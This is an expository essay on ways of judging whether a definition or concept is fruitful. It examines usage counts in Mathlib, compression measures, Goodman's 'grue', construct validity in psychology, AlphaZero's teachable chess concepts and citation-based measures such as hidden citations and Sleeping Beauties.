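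Li and colleagues compared how often theorems and lemmas are used in Lean, which bears on whether use follows people's judgements of importance. Lean treats the words "theorem" and "lemma" identically, so an author who writes "theorem" is usually marking a major result. As expected, declarations marked as theorems are used more, with an average of 5.16 uses against 3.52 for those marked as lemmas. But the principle that two functions with the same values are equal is marked as a lemma and has 15,574 uses, while 48,177 declarations marked as theorems have none. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) likewise found that later use only weakly predicts which theorems mathematicians single out.

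None of these rankings compares a definition with its rivals, which is a deeper problem than noise. If Mathlib had adopted a clumsier definition of a topological space, the same theorems would probably refer to it, and it might even have more uses, because a clumsy definition needs extra lemmas before anyone can work with it.

When Li and colleagues removed Eq.refl from the network, only six other declarations lost their connection to the main body. They take such results as a sign of how many alternative routes mathematics offers. However, the test only checks whether some chain of references, followed in either direction, still links the remaining declarations. It does not show whether the 69,580 arguments that refer to Eq.refl could still be carried out, or how much longer they would become. Finding that out requires comparing versions of the text with and without the definition.

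### How many symbols a definition saves

Suppose that the body of a definition has b symbols, that its name has m, and that introducing it costs c more, for the words "we say that" and the like. Without the definition, writing the idea out n times takes nb symbols. With it, the n occurrences take nm symbols, and stating the definition takes b + c. The saving is therefore

n(b − m) − (b + c).

With b = 20, m = 2 and c = 3, the saving is 18n − 23 symbols. With one occurrence, the definition adds 5 symbols. With two it saves 13, and with a hundred it saves 1,777. This is the simplest form of *compression*. Unlike a usage count, it compares having the definition with not having it.

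Measuring the symbols a definition saves doesn't exclude trivial theorems. Each occurrence of the defined term saves 18 symbols, whether it appears in a deep theorem or in "if 1 has P, then 1 has P", so padding the text raises the saving as well as the count. Rewarding a shorter total text would discourage padding, but an empty text is the shortest, so one must also specify what the text has to cover. That again requires deciding which theorems matter.

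The formula also breaks down when definitions build on each other. If the first of thirty definitions stands for two copies of some symbol, and each later one uses the one before it twice, the last has 2³⁰ symbols, or about a billion, when written out in full. The whole list takes only 90 symbols, counting one for each definition's name and two for its body.

For a definition in the middle of the list, b = 2, m = 1, c = 1 and n = 2, so the formula gives a saving of 2 × 1 − 3 = −1. Deleting the definition and writing out its body in the next layer makes the list one symbol shorter. The same is true of each of the first twenty-nine definitions, but deleting them all would leave a billion symbols. If we delete only every other layer, fifteen definitions remain, each containing four copies of the previous one, and the list shrinks to 75 symbols. A definition in the middle then saves 4 × 3 − 5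 = 7.

So how much a definition saves depends on the other definitions in the library. A program that tested the thirty layers one at a time would correctly find that each layer but the last wastes space on its own, but it would miss that the layers together save a billion symbols. Crediting every layer with the full billion is the opposite mistake, because it counts the same saving thirty times.

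### Compressing everything provable

*Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (Bengio and Malkin, 2024) proposes an objective for training a machine to find interesting theorems that doesn't need people to label theorems as interesting. Under this objective, a good library of theorems takes few bits to describe, and many provable statements can be derived from it in at most k steps, for some fixed k. A new theorem is useful to the extent that adding it improves the library in this sense.

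This objective is better than a count in two ways. Joining ten theorems into one with the word "and" achieves nothing, because the result is about as long as the ten combined. An ugly variant of a theorem already in the library also earns no credit, because it is no shorter and no better for deriving other things. The objective thus compares each candidate with its rivals, unlike usage counts and PageRank.

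Bengio and Whitammer expect a machine with such an objective to invent definitions on its own, since names shorten later statements and proofs. They say a new symbol already helps compression if it occurs more than once. That is slightly too generous, because it ignores the length of the definition itself, which can outweigh the savings when the body is short. If the body has 5 symbols instead of 20, with the same name and overhead as before, two occurrences make the total 2 symbols longer, and three make it 1 symbol shorter.

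The words "many provable statements" raise a more serious difficulty. There are infinitely many provable statements, and most are of no interest, so one has to decide how much each counts before one can say that a library is close to many of them. Bengio and Whitammer suggest testing a related measure, how well a learner guesses which statements are provable, on a part of Mathlib that the learner hasn't seen. This is sensible, but it brings back the selection by human authors that the objective was meant to avoid.

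They also acknowledge that the objective takes too much computation to evaluate. As an approximation, they suggest looking at how, and how often, a theorem is used. In practice, the refined measure may therefore amount to counting uses again.

### Written and expanded length in Mathlib

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, measured how much compression Mathlib contains. They computed three quantities for each of roughly 460,000 items in a snapshot from October 2025. An item's *written length* is the number of tokens in its Lean source. Its *expanded length* is the number of basic terms left after recursively replacing every reference with the full text of what it refers to, down to the core of Lean. Its *depth* is the length of the longest chain of references below it.

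The median written length mostly stays between about 50 and 120 tokens, from items near the bottom to items some 300 layers up. But the expanded length roughly doubles with each layer. The largest expanded length, for a theorem in algebraic geometry, is about 10¹⁰⁴.

Aksenov and colleagues explain this pattern by comparing two simple kinds of text. In one, order doesn't matter, as with tally strokes. Writing 999,999 in strokes takes 999,999 marks, but with names for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 it takes only 54, nine strokes and nine of each name. These five definitions shorten numbers up to a million, and each further definition extends that range tenfold.

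In the other kind of text, order matters, as with strings of the letters *a* and *b*. There are 2²⁰⁰ strings of 200 letters. If we add a hundred abbreviations, we have 102 symbols, and there are fewer than 2²⁰⁰ sequences of 29 or fewer symbols. So some string of 200 letters needs at least 30 symbols, whichever abbreviations we choose. Similarly, some string of 2,000 letters needs at least 300. A hundred abbreviations can't shorten all such strings by more than a factor of about seven.

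Mathlib seems to provide a count of a definition's downstream theorems. Aksenov and colleagues infer that the mathematics people value is a small, highly compressible part of all formally derivable mathematics. They argue that much of the rest resists compression altogether. For instance, the shortest proof that a typical large logical formula can't be satisfied probably has to go through nearly all the possible cases, whatever definitions are used. This is a problem for the objective of compressing everything provable, because if such statements dominate the collection, even the best definitions hardly affect the score.

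The evidence for the inference is suggestive but indirect. The data fit one toy model better than the few others that Aksenov and colleagues tried, but part of the fit may come from the Mathlib contributors' stylistic habit of splitting long proofs into short lemmas, which would by itself keep written lengths steady. Depth also seems to depend on how one extracts the network, since Li and colleagues report only 84 layers for their snapshot less than four months later.

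Aksenov and colleagues found little compression when they kept only definition-like items as abbreviations and expanded everything else. This is the most important result for anyone who wants to score definitions, because it suggests that most of the shortening in Mathlib depends on named theorems and lemmas, which let people cite a proof instead of repeating it. A definition may deserve credit for making it possible to state those lemmas, but we can't tell from the lengths how to divide the credit.

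Their example of a concept that does compress a lot is the *filter*, which unifies different kinds of limit. A function's input can approach a number from both sides, from the left or from the right, or it can tend to plus or minus infinity, and its output can behave in the same five ways. The rule for the limit of one function applied to another involves three such choices, so stating it separately for each combination would take 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 theorems, while stating it with filters takes one.

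Aksenov and colleagues also suggest two scores that a program exploring mathematics could use. One is an item's expanded length divided by its written length. The other is the written length of a theorem's proof divided by that of its statement, so a short statement with a long proof scores highly. They point out that logicians can make the proof-to-statement ratio as high as they like. One example is the theorem that a given formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. A few symbols are enough to name some enormous values of k, but any proof of the theorem within the system must have a length at least proportional to the square root of k, so the ratio is huge. There is a different theorem of this sort for every k, and few of them are interesting on their own.

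As a remedy, they propose a version of PageRank in which the reader's random jumps favour items with high compression scores. An item then ranks highly if it compresses well or if many such items depend on it. The proposal has at least two settings: how often the reader jumps and how to mix the two scores. They expect bad settings to give useless results, with the reader stuck at the axioms or at a single extreme item. They leave open whether their scores agree with what mathematicians find interesting. Gangloff has since found partial agreement for the proof-to-statement ratio. Within a field, the ratio ranks a theorem that mathematicians single out above one that they don't in 67% to 69% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

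### Eliminating definitions from proofs

The expanded length of 10¹⁰⁴ includes the whole proof of a lemma each time another proof cites it. Someone working without definitions could still prove a lemma once and refer back to it, so the expanded length doesn't show that the theorem would be impossible to write down without definitions.

Even definitions proper can be eliminated from proofs without copying out their bodies. Avigad (2001), in *Eliminating Definitions and Skolem Functions in First-Order Logic*, proved that this requires at most a polynomial increase in proof length in any classical first-order theory that proves the existence of at least two things. First-order logic is the standard logic of "for every" and "there is", applied to individual objects. A polynomial increase means that a proof of length N grows to at most about a fixed power of N, such as N² or N³, rather than doubling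 with every layer.

This seems to contradict the thirty layers with their billion symbols. An example in Buss and Johnson (2010), in *The quantifier complexity of polynomial-size iterated definitions in first-order logic*, shows how both can be true. Take a network of two-way roads, and let Tₙ(x, y) mean that one can get from x to y in at most 2ⁿ steps. The natural definition goes through a halfway point:

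Tₙ(x, y): there is a z such that Tₙ₋₁(x, z) and Tₙ₋₁(z, y).

The previous definition occurs twice here, so unwinding thirty layers produces a billion copies of T₀. But there is another way to put it:

Tₙ(x, y): there is a z such that, for every u, if u is x or u is y, then Tₙ₋₁(u, z).

In words, there is a meeting point reachable from either end in half the steps. The two versions are equivalent, but the second uses the previous definition only once. Each layer therefore adds a fixed number of symbols, about sixteen, so thirty layers take around 500 instead of a billion. Jeanne Ferrante and Charles Rackoff developed this trick into a general method that works for repeated definitions of this kind throughout first-order logic.

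How much a definition saves thus depends on the comparison. The thirty definitions of Tₙ save a billion symbols compared with mechanical copying, but at most a few hundred, and perhaps none, compared with the best rewriting. Avigad's theorem only loosely limits savings of the second kind. If the power in its bound were three, a proof of a thousand symbols could still grow to a billion. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to Lean, whose logic is not first-order. But it does mean that a huge expanded length is not a safe guide to how much the definitions contribute.

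It is also a poor guide to whether a reader will understand a formula. The rewritten formula for T₃₀ is short, but it consists of thirty nested clauses about u and z, and few people would recognize it as a statement about roads.

### An abbreviation and a reformulation

The phrase "if and only if" has 14 characters, counting spaces, and mathematicians often write "iff" instead. In a long textbook with 2,000 occurrences, this saves nearly 22,000 characters. Few definitions in the book will save as much, but readers learn no mathematics from the abbreviation. A longer abbreviation would also score lower, even though it stood for the same idea. Counting words or tokens instead of characters removes most of the effect of spelling, but "iff" would still get credit for replacing four words with one.

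Mathlib contains similar cases on a larger scale. Aksenov and colleagues mention an abbreviation concerning vector bundles that takes 7 tokens to write and expands to 10⁴⁸. A special case about infinitesimals takes 8 tokens and expands to about 10³¹. Their ratios of expanded to written length are among the highest in the library because they refer to something deep that was already there. Aksenov and colleagues therefore say that such items contribute little compression of their own.

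Counting the steps in a proof does not distinguish abbreviations from real insights. "Iff" leaves every proof with the same steps, while the Legendre symbol helped Dirichlet replace Gauss's eight cases with two. But if we replace the symbol with its definition throughout Dirichlet's proof, the proof still has two cases, only with longer formulas. In any fixed proof, then, the Legendre symbol is an abbreviation too. It helped Dirichlet find a better proof, and to measure that we would have to know which proof he would have found without it.

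Compression fails in the opposite direction with new ideas, underrating them because there is little text yet for them to shorten. In an 1854 lecture, the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann described curved spaces with any number of dimensions. Geometers had written very little about such spaces, and his concept made their books longer because it let them write about things they had not known how to discuss. Sixty years later, Albert Einstein built his theory of gravity on Riemann's geometry.

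Under the formula for the saving, every definition starts with a score of −(b + c), because n is 0 before anyone has used it. A program that ranked new definitions by this score would always rank the shortest first, whatever they meant. It could instead test each definition on existing mathematics, which would find useful names for phrases that people already repeat. But Riemann's concept would have scored almost nothing on the geometry books of 1853.

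## Use in experiments

Scientists can test an empirical concept on cases nobody has examined yet, so they don't have to judge it only by the texts that already use it. A fruitful empirical concept appears in laws, as Carnap required, and those laws correctly predict new cases. Scientists also gain confidence in a concept when they can measure it in several independent ways and the results agree.

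The French physicist Jean Perrin used agreement of this kind to argue that molecules are real. In *Les Atomes* (1913) he compared about a dozen ways of calculating the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The methods relied on unrelated phenomena, including the jiggling of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay, yet the answers were all near 6 or 7 × 10²³. If molecules didn't exist, there would be no reason for the answers to agree. When people can measure a concept in only one way, the laws they find may just reflect a quirk of the instrument.

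### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that a concept can fit every past observation and still be useless for prediction. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) he defined a new colour word, "grue". If we choose 1 January 2030 as the date in his definition, a thing is *grue* if

- someone examines it before that date and it is green, or
- nobody examines it before that date and it is blue.

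Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So the observations that support "all emeralds are green" fit "all emeralds are grue" just as well. But the first statement implies that an emerald dug up in 2031 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

Goodman used a companion word, "bleen", to answer the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. A thing is "bleen" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to explain "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", so in their language the definition of "green" would mention a date.

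"Grue" is also as exact as "green", and until 2030 a count of the universal statements that fit the data will not distinguish them. Goodman proposed to distinguish them by their history. People *project* a word when they use it to infer something about unexamined cases from examined ones, and a word is more *entrenched* the more often they have projected it or another word for the same things. If two hypotheses fit the data equally well but make conflicting predictions, Goodman prefers the one with the better-entrenched words. His rule therefore favors "green", which people have projected for thousands of years, over "grue", which they have never projected.

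"Green" has the advantage over "grue" because people have actually used it to make predictions about emeralds. A record of success would not be enough to favour it, since every correct prediction they made with "green" would have been just as correct with "grue".

Entrenchment is therefore another score after use, and every new concept starts with none. Goodman saw the problem and softened the rule. It applies only when hypotheses conflict, and a new word can inherit some standing from older words to which it is suitably related. But scientists often value a new concept precisely because it conflicts with an old one about cases that nobody has examined. For example, physicists used to combine speeds by adding them. Someone who walks at speed v along a train moving at speed u moves at u + v relative to the ground. In 1905 Einstein replaced this sum with

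(u + v)/(1 + uv/c²),

where c is the speed of light. For trains the divisor is so close to 1 that no ordinary measurement could tell the two rules apart. For two speeds of half the speed of light, the old rule gives c and Einstein's gives 0.8c. Entrenchment favoured the old rule, which was wrong. A new concept needs some way to prove itself against an established one, and experiments can provide it.

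### A network of predictions

Psychologists have developed the most detailed method for doing this, because they often want to measure things that have no agreed standard, such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such a thing a *construct*, an attribute that people are assumed to have and that their test performance is assumed to reflect. To explain what the attribute is, a psychologist states the laws in which it occurs. For anxiety, these might specify which situations make anxious people sweat and which patients should be more anxious than others. Cronbach and Meehl call the set of laws, some of which must concern observable things, a *nomological network*.

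Cronbach and Meehl accept a new construct if it leads to new laws that observation then confirms, or if it reduces the number of laws needed to predict the same observations. Both tests compare the network of laws that includes the construct with the network that doesn't. The best construct, they write, is the one that supports "the greatest number of inferences, in the most direct fashion". This is close to Carnap's standard, except that the inferences must hold up when tested against data.

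They illustrate the method with an imaginary questionnaire. Students' scores correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no such relation.) The questionnaire might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also dislike failing exams. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense each student is, at 0.55 with how badly the students think while receiving painful electric shocks, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The anxiety theory predicts the positive results, and the near-zero results make ambition an unlikely explanation.

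Psychologists now call the two kinds of result *convergent* and *discriminant* evidence, terms that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. Convergent evidence shows that a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant evidence that it does not agree too closely with measures of different things.

Successful predictions count for more when they are diverse. Psychologists built one scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, to identify hospital patients with a diagnosis of "psychopathic personality". Later studies found raised scores among Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and school pupils whose classmates thought them irresponsible. Cronbach and Meehl remark that no short description of behaviour could cover both the hunters and the actors, yet any clinician familiar with the questionnaire would readily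 guess all these results. This is good evidence that the clinicians had grasped something beyond the original diagnosis, though it would be stronger if they had recorded all their guesses in advance.

When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault, and a determined researcher can always find something to blame. She might divide anxiety into two types so that the result no longer contradicts her theory. Cronbach and Meehl allow this but require her to collect new data before she publishes the revised theory, because she may have tailored her concepts to the first sample, much as one could tailor "grue" to the emeralds examined before 2030.

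### A superfluous trait

Correlations can show that a concept adds nothing. In an invented example, a psychologist proposes a trait called "doggedness", the tendency to keep working after failing. She claims that it differs from conscientiousness, a well-established trait that covers being careful, organized and reliable. She measures both traits in the same people, using questionnaires and teacher ratings. The table gives two possible results.

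| Pair of measures | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Doggedness: questionnaire and teacher | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Conscientiousness: questionnaire and teacher | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The two questionnaires | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| The two teachers' ratings | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Doggedness questionnaire, conscientiousness rating | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire, doggedness rating | 0.25 | 0.55 |

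The convergent evidence, in the top two rows, is the same in both outcomes. If the psychologist reported only that her questionnaire results match what teachers say about doggedness, nobody could tell which outcome she had found.

In outcome A, two measures of one trait agree better than measures of different traits, even those that use the same method, which supports her claim. In outcome B, the doggedness questionnaire agrees with teachers' ratings of conscientiousness as well as with their ratings of doggedness. The two questionnaires also correlate at 0.85, which is as high as could reasonably be expected. Suppose that people who fill in either questionnaire twice get scores that correlate at 0.85, because answers vary a little from day to day. Then two questionnaires that measured exactly the same trait would also correlate at about 0.85.

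We can also calculate what the new concept adds to a prediction. Suppose that each questionnaire alone correlates at 0.30 with finishing a degree. Each then accounts for 0.30², or 9%, of the variation in who finishes. If the questionnaires correlate with each other at r, the two together account for

2 × 0.09/(1 + r).

In outcome A this is 13.3%, so measuring doggedness as well as conscientiousness adds 4.3 percentage points. In outcome B it is 9.7%, so doggedness adds only 0.7 points. Unlike a count of uses, this gain measures what the concept adds, though only for one purpose. The gain might be quite different for another purpose, such as predicting who practises the violin.

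Cronbach and Meehl doubted that one could usually express a test's validity in a single figure. Their example is a test of creativity, defined as independent of knowledge. If the scores correlate at 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of their variation (leaving out random error) has nothing to do with creativity. If they correlate at 0.60 with success at a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, one can tentatively credit creativity with at least 36%. The share due to creativity is then between 36% and 84%.

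The method also takes a lot of work, and psychologists often skip it. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers quantify construct validity with nomological networks, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Measures used once or twice

Counting how often researchers use a construct or a measure would be much easier, but the count is misleading. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to a "toothbrush problem", in which psychologists don't want to use one another's measures. According to the British Psychological Society's article of the same name (2023), the researchers found that psychologists use most measures only once or twice, and that nearly all the widely reused ones belong to clinical psychology.

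Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (2025), in *A Fragmented Field*, combined two large databases in which the American Psychological Association has tracked constructs, measures and research for thirty years. Psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures every year and use most measures very few times. Anvari and colleagues found that the field is becoming more fragmented, with no movement towards shared standards, and they blame this fragmentation for redundancy, confusion and slower progress.

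Iliescu, Greiff and Ziegler argue that there are benign reasons for having many measures as well as questionable ones. New measures can help to develop theories and to check whether a result depends on the instrument, so restricting them might hold psychology back. They may be right about what psychologists should do, but we can still infer little about a measure's quality from a low count if most measures have one or two uses and some of those are good.

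A high count of uses is not much more reliable. The most cited depression scale, the Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression scale, has about 41,300 citations. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measurement Matters* reports that a third of the scale's symptoms appear in none of the other most commonly used scales. Such differences can affect the result of an experiment. In a trial of whole-body heating for depression, treated patients improved significantly more than the placebo group on only one of four depression scales. The researchers reported the three negative results only in the supplementary materials. A tally of uses would add one use for each of the four scales without showing that their results disagreed.

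Counts are also tied to names, and psychologists have long known that names can mislead. In 1904, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike described the *jingle fallacy*, the assumption that two things are the same because they have the same name. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. The *jangle fallacy* is the opposite assumption, that two things differ because they have different names. Treating doggedness as a new trait after outcome B would be an example.

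Both fallacies can reverse a ranking. Suppose psychologists study one trait 120 times, split evenly among three names, and two unrelated traits 50 times each under a single shared name. The shared name gets a count of 100 and each of the three names gets 40, even though the first trait was studied more than twice as often as either of the others. Correcting the counts requires finding out which names refer to the same thing, and that takes the kind of correlational study that counting was supposed to replace.

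### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Researchers can also test a concept by teaching it to someone and checking whether the learner gets better at a task. This takes hours or days instead of decades, and it works even for a concept that has no name. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used this test on concepts they extracted from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

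AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into long lists of numbers, which we can call z. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list, v, of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives v · z, the position's score for the concept. When AlphaZero considers a move, it also explores how the game might continue. The researchers looked for a v that satisfies

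v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ comes from the continuation that AlphaZero prefers and z⁻ from a worse one that it also explored. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Among the lists that met these conditions, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, they used only positions on which two versions of the program, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

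This produced many candidates, so they applied two filters:

- *Teachability.* They took an earlier stage of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions exemplifying a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others.
- *Novelty.* They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct v more accurately than the same number of patterns from human games.

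The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 175 of every 10,000 candidates would pass both. A candidate counted as novel if the network represented it better with AlphaZero's games than with human ones. A human player may still have had the same idea.

The experiment with AI students had a good control group, which trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less on the concept than those who trained on positions exemplifying it. After 50 rounds of training, the concept-trained students reached a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play to reach. But they also improved more than the control group on random positions, so some of the benefit was general. The selected positions may simply have been better training material for chess in general.

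Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took the place of the AI students. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Puzzles were assigned at random to come before or after the study phase. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

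| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One of the puzzles shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster chose the natural move, which brings a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, which tempts Black to drive it back with a pawn, and then retreats it to the same good square. The pawn's advance weakens the protection of Black's king, so White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better game. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. On puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster solved none of four before studying AlphaZero's solutions and two of four afterwards.

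The players did not learn every concept. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the study, describes one that involves giving up material to gain space on the board. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards.

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The standard error looks too small. Players solve whole numbers of puzzles, so any set of 13 changes that matches these results must have an ordinary standard error of at least about 0.3. That would put the gain less than three standard errors from zero, instead of seven. If gains and losses were equally likely,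 at least eight of the ten changes would go in the same direction about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger one.

A more serious weakness is that Schut and colleagues report no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The players may have learned only that the answer to these puzzles tends to be a strange-looking move, and started looking for one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for players who look for unobvious moves all the time. That is plausible, but the AI students had benefited from general lessons as well as specific ones, and the grandmasters could have too. Each player also studied a different set of concepts, so one can't tell whether a player improved because the concepts were teachable or because the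 player learns quickly.

The scoring may also have missed some learning. In the earlier account, Schut and colleagues note that after the lesson the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. The players solved puzzles instead of playing games, so the study does not show whether the concepts made them stronger at chess.

A teachability score of this kind measures how well a student learns to agree with a teacher, so it is informative only if the teacher is reliable. AlphaZero is a reliable teacher because its results against strong opponents show that its moves usually work. Most sciences have no comparable way to check a concept that a machine has just proposed. A student could learn "grue" perfectly and classify every emerald correctly in every test before 2030, so a high score does not by itself show that a concept is fruitful.

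## Adoption and citations

Scientists seldom run teaching experiments on a new concept. They usually judge it by whether colleagues take it up, and the easiest way to measure that is to count the papers that cite its source. People who rely on such counts tend to merge three quantities:

- *use*, or how many people work with the concept;
- *credit*, or how many people cite the work that introduced it;
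- *advance*, or how much further people get with the concept than they would have got with a rival or with none.

A definition's fruitfulness is the advance it makes possible, and adoption and citations can each be high or low without that advance. Everyone who writes an equation uses the equals sign, which Robert Recorde introduced in 1557, but hardly anyone cites him. Physicists all follow Benjamin Franklin's convention about which electric charge to call positive, though the opposite convention would have worked just as well. An author can also cite a definition in a long list of earlier work without using it.

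The argument from adoption to fruitfulness runs as follows:

1. Experts adopt a definition if it helps their work.
2. They can tell whether it helps.
3. Little else affects what they adopt.
4. So a definition that experts have widely adopted probably helps their work.

Anyone who measures adoption by citations must also assume that citations keep pace with use. For some of the best-known concepts they don't.

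### Hidden citations

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described *obliteration by incorporation*, in which scientists stop citing a discovery once everyone knows it. Papers on general relativity, for instance, rarely cite Einstein's 1915 article. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (2023), Meng, Varol and Barabási define a *hidden citation* as a clear reference to a discovery that does not cite its source. They looked for hidden citations in the full text of about 700,000 physics papers.

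They started from the passages in which physicists cite earlier work. A topic model, a statistical program that sorts phrases and documents into groups that tend to occur together, assigned each pairing of a phrase with a cited paper to a topic. Meng and colleagues then set two thresholds:

- A phrase is a *catchphrase* of a topic if more than 95% of its occurrences belong to that topic. In their example, "quantum discord", a term from quantum physics, occurs 1,919 times, and 1,916 of these fall under one topic.
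- A paper is *foundational* for a topic if it accounts for more than 5% of the topic's pairings. For quantum discord, 2,091 of 9,742 pairings point to one paper from 2001.

A paper that uses a catchphrase but cites none of the topic's foundational papers counts as a hidden citation. As a check, specialists in two fields named the foundational papers for ten topics each, and the program had found 90% of those papers.

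The search found 343 topics with hidden citations. Their foundational papers averaged 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, had 8.8. Counting hidden citations moves it from eighth to first among the foundational papers.

The average covers only topics that have hidden citations. A few extreme papers probably raise it, because in the trend that Meng and colleagues fitted, a topic with 5,000 ordinary citations has only about 1,000 hidden ones. They call their figures for single papers provisional, since the method works on whole topics.

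They found that the chance that a paper mentioning a topic also cites the topic's source falls by about 20% over twenty years. The chance is also lower for topics that physicists mention more often, with a correlation of −0.61. Part of that correlation may be arithmetic, since the number of mentions is the denominator of the chance. If the rest is real, citation counts most understate the concepts that people discuss most.

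In about 60% of cases, the paper with the hidden citation cites another work, often a review or a textbook, that cites the original source. Following these chains could recover some of the missing credit. Searching for the author's own name for the concept would work less well, because other people usually supplied the name later, and 78.8% of the foundational papers don't contain the catchphrase in their title or abstract.

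Some citations go uncounted simply because of where they appear. *An increasing citation black hole in ecology and evolution* reports that in 2012 an average of 6% of references were in online supplements, which citation databases don't index. Counts also differ between databases. In *Forsaking your own*, Mir and Ausloos (2025) found that a single article from 1980 had 45 citations in Scopus, 93 in Web of Science and 205 in Google Scholar.

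Counting mentions in the full text would solve several of these problems, but a mention is still weak evidence of an advance. A paper that names inflation once in its introduction would count as much as one that derives a new prediction from it. Authors also mention work to criticize it. *The Matthew effect in empirical data* notes that criticized papers have a high impact, although Meng and colleagues found little negative comment on their foundational papers.

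### Help for whom?

Experts plausibly adopt what helps their work, but a definition can help a researcher without helping the inquiry. For example, the inventor of a psychological measure gets a publication even if nobody reuses the measure.

Experts may also adopt a definition because others already have. Someone who prefers a rival definition has to translate every result she borrows and explain her choice to every reader, so the common definition may serve her better even if the rival would have served everyone better from the start. Franklin's sign convention for electric charge survives for this reason. In such cases, the definition is useful because it is popular, so its popularity doesn't show that it was the better choice.

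Wide adoption also shows at most that a concept did better than the rivals people knew about. Most mid-eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. They gave up this explanation after Antoine Lavoisier proposed one based on oxygen. A count of users in 1760 would have shown phlogiston far ahead, but nobody had yet proposed the concept of oxygen.

### How long a verdict can take

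Experts sometimes overlook a useful idea for decades, which should not happen if they can tell what helps them. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, called this *delayed recognition*, and the researcher Anthony van Raan later named the neglected papers *Sleeping Beauties*.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured the delay for more than 22 million papers. Let c(t) be the number of citations a paper receives t years after publication, and let m be the year in which this number peaks. Draw a straight line from the paper's count in year 0 to its count in year m, and let l(t) be the height of the line in year t. The paper's *beauty coefficient* is

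B = the sum, from t = 0 to t = m, of (l(t) − c(t))/max(1, c(t)).

If a paper gets no citations for five years and ten in the sixth, its line passes through 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and its B is 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20. A paper whose citations follow that line has a B of 0. Ke and colleagues date the awakening to the year in which the count is furthest from the line. The table lists five of their fifteen highest-scoring papers.

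| Paper | Published | Awakening | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freundlich on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 | 11,600 |
| Hummers and Offeman on making graphitic oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 10,769 |
| Pearson on lines and planes of closest fit | 1901 | 2002 | 3,978 |
| Wilson on inferring a proportion from a sample | 1927 | 1999 | 2,736 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics | 1935 | 1994 | 2,258 |

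Several of the neglected papers in statistics introduced definitions or methods that are now standard, including Kendall's rank correlation coefficient and Fisher's exact test. *Statistical modelling of citation exchange between statistics journals* gives another example, a 1971 paper by Alan Hawkes that researchers rarely cited for forty years and then discovered, "though its author no longer needs promotion".

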